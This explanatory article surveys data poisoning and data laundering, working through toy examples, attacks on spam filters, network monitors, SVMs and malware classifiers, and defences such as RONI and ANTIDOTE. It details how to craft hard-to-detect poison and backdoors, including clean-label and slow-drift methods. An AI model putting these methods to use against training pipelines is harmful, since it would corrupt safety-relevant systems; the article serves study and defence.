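# Data poisoning of policing, driving and cybersecurity models trained on laundered data

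## What data poisoning and laundered data are

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that a machine-learning model makes errors, either broadly or on particular inputs the attacker chose in advance. Laundered data is data whose origin someone has obscured, removed or falsified before training. The two problems can occur together when developers train on data that other people produced, as they usually do for malware detectors, crime forecasts and the vision systems of cars. Developers who cannot tell where their examples came from lose one of the better ways to detect tampering.

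### How a corrupted example changes a model

Most of these models learn by supervised training, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A developer feeds labelled examples to a training algorithm, which adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels. Once deployed, the model receives new inputs without labels. For a malware detector, an example is a file and its label is malicious or harmless. For a driving system, an example may be a camera image, labelled with the name of the road sign it shows. In predictive policing (the use of statistical models to forecast where crime will occur or whom it will involve), an example may be one square of a city map in one week, labelled with the number of crimes that police recorded there.

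Poisoning is possible because the training algorithm has no access to the facts behind the labels, so a false label affects the model in the same way as a true one.

A toy classifier shows how data poisoning works. Suppose each example is a single number and there are two classes with 100 training points each. The first class averages 2, the second averages 8, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at 5. An attacker then adds ten points at 15, labeled as the first class. That class now has 110 points that add up to 200 + 150 = 350, so its average rises to 3.18 and the boundary moves to (3.18 + 8) / 2 = 5.59. The classifier now assigns inputs between 5 and 5.59, such as 5.3, to the first class instead of the second, but it classifies inputs at 3 or 7 as before.

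The drop in ordinary performance depends on how widely the points spread. If both classes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the original rule is right on 99.87 per cent of fresh inputs and the poisoned rule on 99.59 per cent. On a test of 200 inputs, the poisoned rule would make on average about half a mistake more, too small a difference to prompt an investigation.

A checker who plotted the training data would spot the poison immediately, because a point at 15 has the first class's label but lies beyond nearly all of the second class. The attacker can make the poison harder to spot by using more points with less extreme values. Pushing the boundary past 5.3 takes one point at 63, five at 15, or 27 at 4.9. The point at 63 is obviously wrong. The 27 points at 4.9 are correctly labelled, since they lie on the first class's side of the original boundary, and only their number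 is unusual. A person who checked them one at a time would probably accept them all as borderline cases.

Poisoning differs from evasion, the other main way of making a classifier fail, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. For example, markings on a stop sign can make a sound classifier read it as a speed limit sign. In the toy example, an evader who wants the input at 5.3 to count as first class has to move it below 5, while a poisoner leaves the input alone and moves the boundary past it. An older vocabulary, which *Security Matters* (2018) traces to Barreno and colleagues, calls attacks on training "causative" and attacks that leave training alone "exploratory". An evader has to repeat the work for each input, whereas poison stays in the model until somebody removes its effect or retrains the model. NIST also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which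 the attacker changes the model's parameters directly and needs no bad examples.

### Which inputs fail, and what the labels look like

Researchers usually classify poisoning attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than a hundred papers on poisoning and sorts the attacks into three groups, illustrated with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs.

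Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. In the illustration, the poisoned points rotate the boundary between the two kinds of sign, and the model starts to classify stop signs in general as speed limit signs. Security researchers call this an attack on availability because people switch off a tool that is wrong often enough.

Targeted poisoning causes chosen errors on chosen inputs while the model otherwise works normally. The decision boundary stays roughly where it was, except in a small region around a chosen input, such as one particular stop sign. The target can also be a group of inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes poisoning in terms of two populations, one on which the attacker wants the model to fail and one on which it should keep working. The first can be any recognisable part of the data, such as one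 family of malicious programs or one district of a city.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or phrase the attacker has picked. The poisoned examples contain the trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label, so the model learns to associate the two. A backdoored model could recognize ordinary stop signs but classify any stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both some of the training data and the input at the time of use. This makes the attack harder to carry out, but the backdoor works on inputs nobody had thought of during training.

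Triggers vary in how easily a person could spot them. Cinà and colleagues describe three kinds. Patches overwrite a small part of the image with a fixed pattern. Functional triggers spread a faint change across the whole image, for instance by blending or warping it. Semantic triggers are ordinary things in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. Patches are easy to make, but a person who looks through the training images may notice the repeated mark, whereas sunglasses arouse no suspicion even though they are plainly visible.

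Attacks can also be sorted by what they do to the labels. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the examples as they are. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) notes that the flips may be random or aimed. According to Cinà and colleagues, random flips can do far less damage than the best selection of the same size, but finding that selection is computationally intractable, so attackers have to approximate it. The toy classifier is fairly resistant to label flipping, since an attacker would have to relabel twelve typical second-class points at 8 to move the boundary past 5.3.

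In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example carries a label that a human checker would accept, as the 27 points at 4.9 did. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which deals with systems that interpret spoken commands, distinguishes clean-label backdoor attacks from dirty-label ones, in which the attacker inserts the trigger and also switches the label. A clean-label attacker inserts the trigger but keeps the original label, which makes the poison harder for a human curator to catch. The attacker then has to add a further, carefully computed distortion for the backdoor to take hold.

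An accurately labelled picture can do harm because of how deep neural networks work. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and uses them to classify the image. Cinà and colleagues explain that a change to the pixels too small for a person to see can be a large change in the features. So the attacker takes an image that anyone would label "speed limit" and alters it until its features nearly match those of one particular stop sign. A model trained on that image learns to associate those features with "speed limit", and so misclassifies the stop sign. In this technique, called feature collision, the attacker assumes that the developer keeps the network's feature-producing layers fixed and trains only the last step. Later work found that the technique is less effective when the attacker does not know exactly which layers those are.

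*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) cautions that clean-label attacks may still use examples the attacker has modified. A label is clean if it matches the one a human would give, but there is no agreed measure of how clean an example is. Only one of the clean-label attacks in the survey uses completely unmodified examples, and it changes the order in which the training algorithm receives them.

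The clean-label idea also depends on people being able to look at an example and judge its label. They can do this for photographs of road signs, but only an expert with time to spare can do it for computer files. A checker can hardly do it at all for a crime count attached to a map square, because the correct count can't be worked out from the square and the date.

Researchers report three measures for most of these attacks. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker controls. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with. In the toy example, the poison rate is 10 in 210, or 4.8 per cent. The attack succeeds on the one input it was meant for, and clean accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

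The three measures mean little on their own. A high success rate is unimpressive if clean accuracy falls sharply, because the developer will discard the model. A low poison rate may still be more than an attacker can achieve. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10 per cent of the training set as a small amount of poison, which is reasonable for comparing laboratory attacks, but one outside contributor to a large dataset would seldom control a tenth of it. The poison rate should therefore be compared with the share of the data that a real attacker could access.

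### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

The attacker cannot set the model's boundary by hand. The attacker chooses some data, and the developer's own training does the rest. Cinà and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another. Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, and θ the model's adjustable parameters. The inner problem is the developer's:

θ(P) = the θ that minimises the training loss on D and P together

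The outer problem is the attacker's:

choose P, within the permitted changes, so that the attacker's loss at θ(P) is as low as possible

The attacker searches among all the batches of poison they could plausibly insert. They want the batch for which the model that best fits the clean data plus the poison is the one they would most like the developer to have. The limits on "permitted changes" are meant to keep the poison hard to notice. They may cap the number of poisoned examples, restrict how far each image may depart from the original, or forbid any change of label.

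The kinds of attack differ only in the attacker's loss. In indiscriminate poisoning, this loss is low when the model's error on ordinary inputs is high. In targeted poisoning, it is the sum of two terms, the error on clean inputs and the error on the target inputs when scored against the labels the attacker wants. Minimizing the first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, while minimizing the second makes it assign the attacker's labels to the target inputs. A backdoor attack uses the same two terms but adds the trigger to the inputs in the second.

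For the toy classifier, the inner problem is taking an average, so an attacker can solve the whole thing by hand, as in the sums with 63, 15 and 4.9. For a neural network, the attacker would in principle need a complete training run to test each candidate batch of poison, and may want to compare a great many batches. Attackers therefore approximate. Some methods calculate how a slight shift in one poisoned point would change the trained model, move the point in the most damaging direction, and repeat. Others craft the poison against a substitute model trained on similar data and rely on the poison also working against the real one. Feature collision is another shortcut, because it avoids solving the nested problem altogether.

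Indiscriminate attacks are especially difficult because the attacker wants to maximise error on the same sort of data on which the developer's training minimises it. The clean-label versions that worked against deep networks assumed that the attacker could perturb a large fraction of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it remained unclear whether such attacks could seriously subvert deep networks in practical settings. Targeted poisoning and backdoors are easier because the model can learn the attacker's exception while still fitting the clean data almost perfectly. This also makes them harder to detect. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a simple check for indiscriminate poison, which is to see whether adding a batch of data lowers accuracy on a clean validation set. An attack designed to keep that accuracy high can pass this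 check.

### Four routes into the training data

An attacker's easiest route is a public source, which requires no break-in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the shared datasets and tools of machine learning to a common well. Developers save a great deal of effort by drawing on it, but an attacker who quietly manipulates a small portion of one dataset reaches every system that trains on it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, observes that it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Systems that learn from their own users are vulnerable in the same way. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to pick up language from conversation, and in 2016 it picked up offensive statements. Cinà and colleagues count this among the cases of poisoning in practice.

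A supplier is the second route. Developers buy or download finished datasets, and they also take over models that somebody else has already trained, so that poison in the first training can come along with the model. The extreme case is outsourcing, where a customer hands over data and gets back a trained model. The customer then never sees what the supplier actually trained on. All the customer can do is test accuracy on data held back for the purpose, and a model with a backdoor will pass that test. (An indiscriminately poisoned one would fail it, so a malicious supplier has little use for that method.)

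Labellers are the third group. Large datasets need many people, or automatic tools, to label their examples, and whoever controls that step can flip labels without changing any image or file. Outside contributors can submit any example they like, but somebody else labels it. NIST calls this restriction a "label limit", and clean-label poisoning attacks work within it.

The fourth is an insider, who can change examples, labels or both at any stage. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* considers a training set that starts out clean and is corrupted later, through an insider, through further collection or because the model keeps learning while in use. The developer then has an advantage, because later data can be compared with the original set, but only if someone recorded what arrived when.

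Data can also pass through several of these routes in turn. A file that a stranger uploads to a public site may go to a company that compiles datasets, then to a contractor who labels the data, then to the developer. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and how it changed. That record can go missing at each handover, as easily through neglect as on purpose.

### Data laundering, in three senses

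The phrase "data laundering" has had at least three uses. ZDNet's *Cyber-criminals boost sales through 'data laundering'* (2015) used it to describe how sellers hide, strip or invent the origin of stolen data so that lawful businesses can use it. In Security Boulevard's *Data Laundering Poses Privacy, Security Risks* (2021), Andrew Barratt of the security firm Coalfire called this an old problem in the data trade. The article proposes a chain of custody as the remedy, in which buyers check their sources and those sources check theirs.

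In 2022, Andy Baio, an American writer and technologist, used the phrase differently, to describe companies using datasets assembled by non-commercial researchers in commercial products. In a passage that Nieman Lab reproduced, he argued that companies avoid accountability, and perhaps legal liability, by leaving data collection and model training to non-commercial organizations. He wrote that it was unclear whether training on copyrighted works infringes copyright, but that infringement is harder to argue when the collection and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

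*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a third meaning. Here the company that trains a language model first paraphrases other people's texts. It trains on the paraphrases and can later claim that it never used the originals. Rights holders who query the model with their own texts to check whether they were used in training then do little better than chance.

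These three practices differ in what is obscured and from whom. A buyer of stolen data may not know where it came from. In Baio's sense, the origin may be known, but it becomes hard to establish who is responsible for the data. In the sense of Li and colleagues, the trainer knows the origin, having rewritten the data, but outsiders cannot tell. In all three cases, the data reaches some later point with its history missing, false or no longer linked to anyone responsible. Laundered data, in the broad sense that covers all three, is data whose origin someone has obscured, removed or falsified before its use in training. This definition requires neither theft nor an intention to harm the model.

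Laundering and poisoning can occur separately. A stolen dataset with its origin removed may be accurate in every entry, and a model trained on it may work very well. An attacker can also poison a dataset whose history is fully documented. Someone who launders data may not know it is poisoned. For example, a reseller who deletes the source field to hide a theft also unintentionally deletes the evidence that one contributor supplied all the suspicious examples. Laundering might occasionally even hinder the attacker, since a backdoor that depends on an exact phrase may well be lost when the text is thoroughly rewritten.

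Laundering removes evidence of who supplied the data. The better the attacker disguises the individual examples, the more the defender needs that evidence. In the toy classifier, the ten points at 15 are so strange that a checker would reject them whoever had sent them. The 27 points at 4.9 each pass inspection, so to catch them the defender would need a record showing that they all came from one account in one afternoon.

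Losing the record of where data came from also causes problems at later stages. Some defences need a core of trusted examples, and *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* names time stamps and data provenance as ways to identify one. Laundered data has neither, or has false ones. If someone finds a poisoned example after the model is in use, the natural next step is to remove everything else from the same source and retrain. Without a known source, the developer can only remove that example and guess which others are poisoned.

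A provenance record shows which police department or antivirus company a file came from, but not whether the file is accurate. A trusted supplier can unknowingly pass on poisoned data, and an insider with access to the data may also have access to the records.

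## Spam filters, worm signatures and network monitors, 2004 to 2012

An attacker can poison a spam filter without help from an insider or a dishonest supplier, because the filter trains on incoming mail and spammers write much of it. Intrusion detectors have the same weakness, because they learn what normal traffic looks like from traffic that any outsider can send. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe this in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" access to existing training data, but anyone who can send data has "append" access. Operators can't stop retraining to prevent poisoning, because spam and network traffic keep changing and an old model goes out of date. For these reasons, most early experiments on poisoning deal with security tools.

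### How an innocent word gets a spam score

A Bayesian spam filter uses past mail to estimate how strongly each word suggests spam, then combines the estimates for the words in a new message. Spammers soon began designing messages to get past these filters. Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that they had not yet succeeded and that his own filtering rate was still above 99.7 per cent.

In 2004 John Graham-Cumming tried two ways of beating POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter he worked on. He first padded spam with random words, and only 0.04 per cent of the messages got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the message, so the sender learns that it arrived. He trained a second filter on the words that had worked, and after sending 10,000 messages to a single user he had a small set of words that would get spam past POPFile. Graham-Cumming conceded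 in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that this method was hardly practical, and a user could defeat it by turning off remote images.

Both tricks are closer to evasion than to poisoning, though people called them "Bayesian poisoning". Stern, Mason and Shepherd attacked the training itself in the same year. By Graham-Cumming's account, they added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test sets. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

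Graham-Cumming's article also describes his own training attack, in which he fed a filter spam messages whose body was one random eight-letter word. Each new word added to the filter's spam vocabulary and so slightly lowered the probability attached to every real spam word. With 341,700 of these messages, 100 for each real spam in the test, the filter caught just under 97 per cent of spam, down from 99.8 per cent. The attack needed about 3,400 poisoned messages for each extra spam delivered.

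In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did far more damage with far less mail. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, and they wanted it to reject legitimate mail until its users gave up on it. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its staff receive. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

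score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of training spam that contains the word, and h is the share of legitimate training mail that contains it. SpamBayes also adjusts each word's score towards a neutral value, and the adjustment is larger for rarer words.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's surname appears in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its score is 0, before the correction. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages that contain the surname, the share s rises to 101 in 5,101, or 1.98 per cent, while h stays at 0.2 per cent, so the score rises to 0.91. The attack does most harm to rarer words that had marked a message as legitimate, and changes the scores of common words much less. If "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, the same attack raises its score from 0.04 to 0.19.

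To classify a message, SpamBayes combines the message's most extreme word scores, up to 150 of them, into one number. By default, it labels the message legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

An attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's mail will contain can send all of them. Nelson and colleagues point out that one word's score does not affect another's, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look more legitimate. Adding words therefore never hurts the attacker. They tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, which includes slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1 per cent, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

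This was clean-label poisoning, since the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam in the training set. It came years before the vision experiments that made the idea familiar.

The attack was less subtle than the 1 per cent figure suggests, because its messages were very long. At 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86 per cent of the total text. Limiting how much the filter learned from any one message would probably have weakened the attack.

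Nelson and colleagues also tested a less conspicuous attack that targeted particular messages. In their example, a contractor tries to stop a customer from receiving rival bids by sending the customer spam that contains the names of competitors, their staff and their products. The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

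### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how each candidate message affects the filter before adding it to the training set. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It averages the results over five draws and rejects the candidate if the damage is large. Using so few training messages makes the test sensitive, since the candidate is one message in 21.

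In a small trial, RONI caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Training on a dictionary message made the filter misclassify, on average, at least 6.8 legitimate messages that it had previously classified correctly. For ordinary spam, the average was at most 4.4. Each test set had only about 25 legitimate messages, so even ordinary spam could noticeably reduce accuracy, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 isn't wide. Nelson and colleagues called the results preliminary.

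RONI could not distinguish the contractor's messages from ordinary spam, because they harm a bid that has not yet arrived and nothing in the test set reveals that harm. The researchers also tried resetting the thresholds after each round of training, because an attack that raises all scores should leave their order unchanged. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the mail.

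A record of senders might have helped where RONI failed, but SpamBayes learns from word counts. An operator who hasn't kept the original mail can see from these counts that a surname has appeared in 101 spam messages, but not whether they came from one sender or 101.

### Worm signatures and automatic labels

Some spam filters rely on a person to decide which training messages are spam. Researchers built automatic signature generators to stop worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) without a person labeling the traffic. These generators collected suspicious traffic and turned the patterns they found in it into blocking rules. Anyone who could send suspicious-looking traffic could therefore supply training examples and, in effect, choose their label.

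Nelson and colleagues recount how Chung and Mok used this weakness to turn a generator called Autograph into a tool for denial-of-service attacks. The attacking machine first misbehaved so that Autograph would mark it as suspicious. It then sent traffic resembling that of legitimate users, and Autograph produced rules that blocked those users.

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) studied Polygraph, which generated signatures for worms that change their code from copy to copy. One kind of signature matches traffic only if it contains every feature on a list. If early copies of a worm all carry a feature the worm doesn't need, the generator may put it on the list, and later copies without it will get through the filter. Newsome and colleagues also described the opposite attack, in which spurious features in the worm samples cause the filter to block harmless traffic that shares them. They did not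 try it on a real system, but Nelson and colleagues tested a similar idea on SpamBayes. Kloft and Laskov list Perdisci and colleagues' 2006 attack on signature generators among the effective attacks of the period.

### Poisoning a network monitor slowly

Other tools learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied such a monitor for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that join smaller networks. The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and looks for anomalies in the remaining variation.

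An attacker who plans to flood a target with traffic can prepare by sending extra, irregular traffic along the same route while the monitor is training. PCA then treats the greater variation on that route as normal, so the later flood stands out less. On clean data, the monitor missed 4 per cent of attacks. Adding an average of 4 per cent to the traffic on the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. In a gradual version, which the researchers named Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the volume by 5 per cent each week. After three weeks, the attack had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection.

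PCA is easy to distort because it measures variation by squared distance. One reading ten units from the average counts as much as a hundred readings one unit away. Giving PCA more components did not help. ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues developed, replaces the squared-distance calculation with one from robust statistics that gives extreme readings less influence. Poisoning had little effect on the new model, and under attack it kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms than ordinary PCA did.

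Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme readings, but a patient attacker can send a long series of unremarkable ones. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far such a series can shift a simpler detector, which turns each web request into a point and keeps a centre, the average of past points. The detector accepts a new point within a radius r of the centre, and updates the centre as it goes.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies 3r from the centre. The attacker then has to move the centre 2r towards the request. The best method is to place each poisoned point at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the malicious request. Each accepted point shifts the centre and the edge slightly towards the request, so the next point can go a little further out.

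If each accepted point has a weight of 1/100, a point at the edge moves the centre by r/100, and 200 points move it by 2r. Now suppose that the centre is the average of all points ever accepted, and that there were 100 at the start. The first poisoned point moves it by r/101, the next by r/102, and so on. After i points, the centre has moved by

r × (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/100)

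To move the centre by 2r, i must be about 100 × (e² − 1), or roughly 640. The difference grows quickly for more distant targets. Moving the centre by 4r takes 400 points when each has a fixed weight, but about 5,360 when the detector averages all points.

A detector that never discards old data adapts slowly to an attack, but it adapts just as slowly to changes in legitimate traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore examined detectors that discard one old point for each new one. They considered dropping the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new one. Under every rule, the attacker's progress was roughly proportional to the number of points sent. They then tried 20 kinds of exploit against a detector trained on 250 real web requests, and the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35 per cent of the training points.

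All these sums assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Normally honest requests arrive too and pull the centre back, more strongly the further it has moved. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic and D the distance the centre has moved so far. With a weight of 1/100, each new point moves the centre forward by νr/100 on average and back by (1 − ν)D/100. The two cancel when

D = r × ν / (1 − ν)

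An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 2r, the attacker would need to control two-thirds of all traffic, so the 200-point attack is much less alarming than it first appears.

The exploits in the experiment, however, lay close to the edge and needed shifts of only 0.06r to 0.18r, which corresponds to 5.5 to 15.2 per cent of the traffic. The formula gave a threshold of 15.2 per cent for one exploit against a Microsoft web server, and in simulation the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent.

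The formula no longer holds if the centre moves so far that the detector starts to reject honest requests, because those requests then stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the false-alarm rate and suspending updates when it passes a limit, which they set at 0.5 per cent in their tests. Their findings are reassuring for a busy site, where even a twentieth of the traffic would be hard for an attacker to produce, but less so for a quiet server. The simplest version of the detector stores only the centre, so an operator who noticed that it had drifted would have no list of past requests to search for the ones that moved it.

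### Computing the most harmful point

In the attacks on SpamBayes and on the moving centre, a person could work out the best poison from the learning rule. The best poison is much less obvious for a support vector machine (SVM), which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. Only the training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the boundary, so a new point may shift it considerably or not at all.

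Their solution was to search for the point by computer. The attacker copies a training example, gives it the wrong label and adds it to the training set. The next step is to calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the example would most increase the trained model's error on a separate validation set. The attacker moves the example slightly in that direction and repeats the calculation until the error stops rising. In symbols, the attacker looks for the poisoned point x that maximises

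L(x) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₓ(vₖ))

The vₖ are the validation examples, the yₖ are their true labels (+1 or −1), and fₓ is the score from an SVM trained with x included. An example that the SVM classifies correctly by a large enough margin adds nothing to the sum.

This is a case of the two nested optimisations, because the developer's training produces fₓ. Biggio and colleagues showed that the SVM's solution changes smoothly with x as long as no training point joins or leaves the margin. The attacker can therefore use a formula to predict how a small change in x will affect the model, and then update the solution after making the change.

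They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, training each classifier on 100 images. In the runs they illustrate, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Each search began by flipping an image's label, which alone raised the error rate much less. The search then altered the image itself. In one case, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened, making it look like a 1.

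That is a large effect for a poison rate of about 1 per cent, but 100 images is a very small training set. The attacker also knew every image in it, which Biggio and colleagues admit is generally unrealistic, although a similar set of images might work. They also assumed that the attacker could choose the label, which fails if a trusted person assigns it. The search produces a list of numbers, and the attacker needs a real object that matches it. Any grid of pixel values is an image, but a list of byte-pattern frequencies may not correspond to any valid web request, a problem Kloft and Laskov had run into with their exploits. Biggio and colleagues expected the practical danger to come from places such as public malware repositories, where outsiders can supply the samples that security companies train on.

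### Reports of poisoning at Gmail

Nearly all this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own copies of a system. Elie Bursztein, who leads Google's anti-abuse research, gave a rare account from a live service in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

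These spammers could get mail labelled as legitimate, whereas Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker's messages would always enter the training set as spam. The researchers expected that attack mail labelled as legitimate would be more powerful and could put spam in people's inboxes. It is unclear whether that happened at Gmail, because Bursztein gave no figures for any effect on the filter. The claim that the reports were coordinated attempts to poison the filter is plausible, but it is Google's own interpretation. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that scores senders' reputations, so a shift in one classifier might have changed little for users.

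Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly handles a fixed set of curated examples. He also advises developers to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. This limit works only if the developer can tell users apart, and Bursztein describes a busy black market where a single spammer can buy accounts and addresses to pose as many independent users.

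## Copied antivirus verdicts and poisoned malware classifiers, 2010 to 2026

Judging whether a program is malicious takes a specialist, whereas Gmail's users can label their own mail. Severi, Meyer and colleagues write in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) that a malware classifier may need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. That is far more than a company's specialists could examine, so developers take most of their labels from existing antivirus products.

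### How antivirus votes become labels

Developers of malware classifiers often get their training files and labels from a shared scanning service such as VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a file, and VirusTotal scans it with more than 70 commercial antivirus engines and reports which of them flagged it. Developers download the files with these reports and apply a rule that turns the engines' verdicts on each file into a label.

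Datasets differ in how many antivirus engines must flag a program before it is labelled malicious. EMBER, a public collection of data on 1.1 million Windows programs, labels a program malicious only if at least 40 engines flagged it. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) labelled an Android app malicious if at least four engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three.

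Counting votes makes sense if antivirus engines make mistakes independently. Suppose four engines each wrongly flag one harmless file in 100. If their errors are independent, all four will flag the same harmless file only once in 100 million files. If three of them copy the first, all four will flag one in 100. A developer who counts votes can't tell these situations apart, because a company that copies a verdict publishes it as its own, and the report shows four company names and four verdicts either way. When the other engines copy one engine, an attacker needs to fool only that one.

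### A test with harmless files

Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, publicly demonstrated the copying of antivirus verdicts in January 2010. Before that, a German computer magazine had created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

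Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 clean files. It added false detections for ten of them and re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten marked files, with as many as 14 companies doing so.

Kaspersky conceded that some of these detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, the general rules by which engines spot suspicious files. Results for the ten unmarked files could have shown how many, but the post gives none. ESET, a rival that had not followed Kaspersky's lead, added in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had merely called them "suspicious" in its online scanner. Fourteen is therefore the upper end of the result, and copying may not explain all of it. Still, 14 false votes would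 be more than enough to label a harmless file as malware under the four-vote rule, though not under EMBER's.

Kaspersky blamed the copying on the way magazines tested antivirus products. Cheap tests ran each product on as many as a million files, too many for the testers to check by hand, so the testers relied partly on what other scanners had found. A product could lose marks for correctly passing a clean file that its rivals had flagged, and copying the rivals was a way to avoid this. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* also described the copying as a problem to which no vendor, including Kaspersky, was immune.

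Kaspersky and ESET later resolved their disagreement in a joint Securelist post, *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false detections can spread from one vendor to another and bias product tests. They also noted that Hispasec, the company behind VirusTotal, had never endorsed using the service to validate samples. Developers who train classifiers on VirusTotal's votes are using it for much the same purpose.

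### The allegations of 2015

In 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of spending a decade tricking rivals' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* carried their account, in which the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of the products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The former employees said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

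In the 2010 test, Kaspersky had marked its own harmless files as malicious and waited to see which other companies did the same. The former employees described a different method, in which engineers allegedly put bad code into a common piece of software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' engines would flag the doctored file, and might start to flag the clean version too if the two were similar enough. The former employees said Microsoft was a target because many smaller companies followed its detections.

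Kaspersky strongly denied the allegations. In a statement that SecurityWeek published, it acknowledged only the "one-time experiment" of 2010, with 20 harmless files. (Reuters gave the number as ten in the text that Lincoln Daily News carried, which leaves out the ten unmarked files.) The test shows that Kaspersky knew how false verdicts could spread, but it is weak evidence of a secret campaign because Kaspersky itself had publicised it. According to a passage in Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, the former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, so outsiders have little to check without a named file or a date.

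### Ransomware variants on a sharing platform

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a different kind of manipulation under the name "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, a group of related programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment. Someone had submitted many samples of the family to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time.

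The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same compile time. McAfee's researchers concluded that someone had used a tool to turn one file into many mutants. Some of the mutants wouldn't run but still received the ransomware family's label. A classifier trained on them would count one program many times and might learn to associate features of broken files with ransomware.

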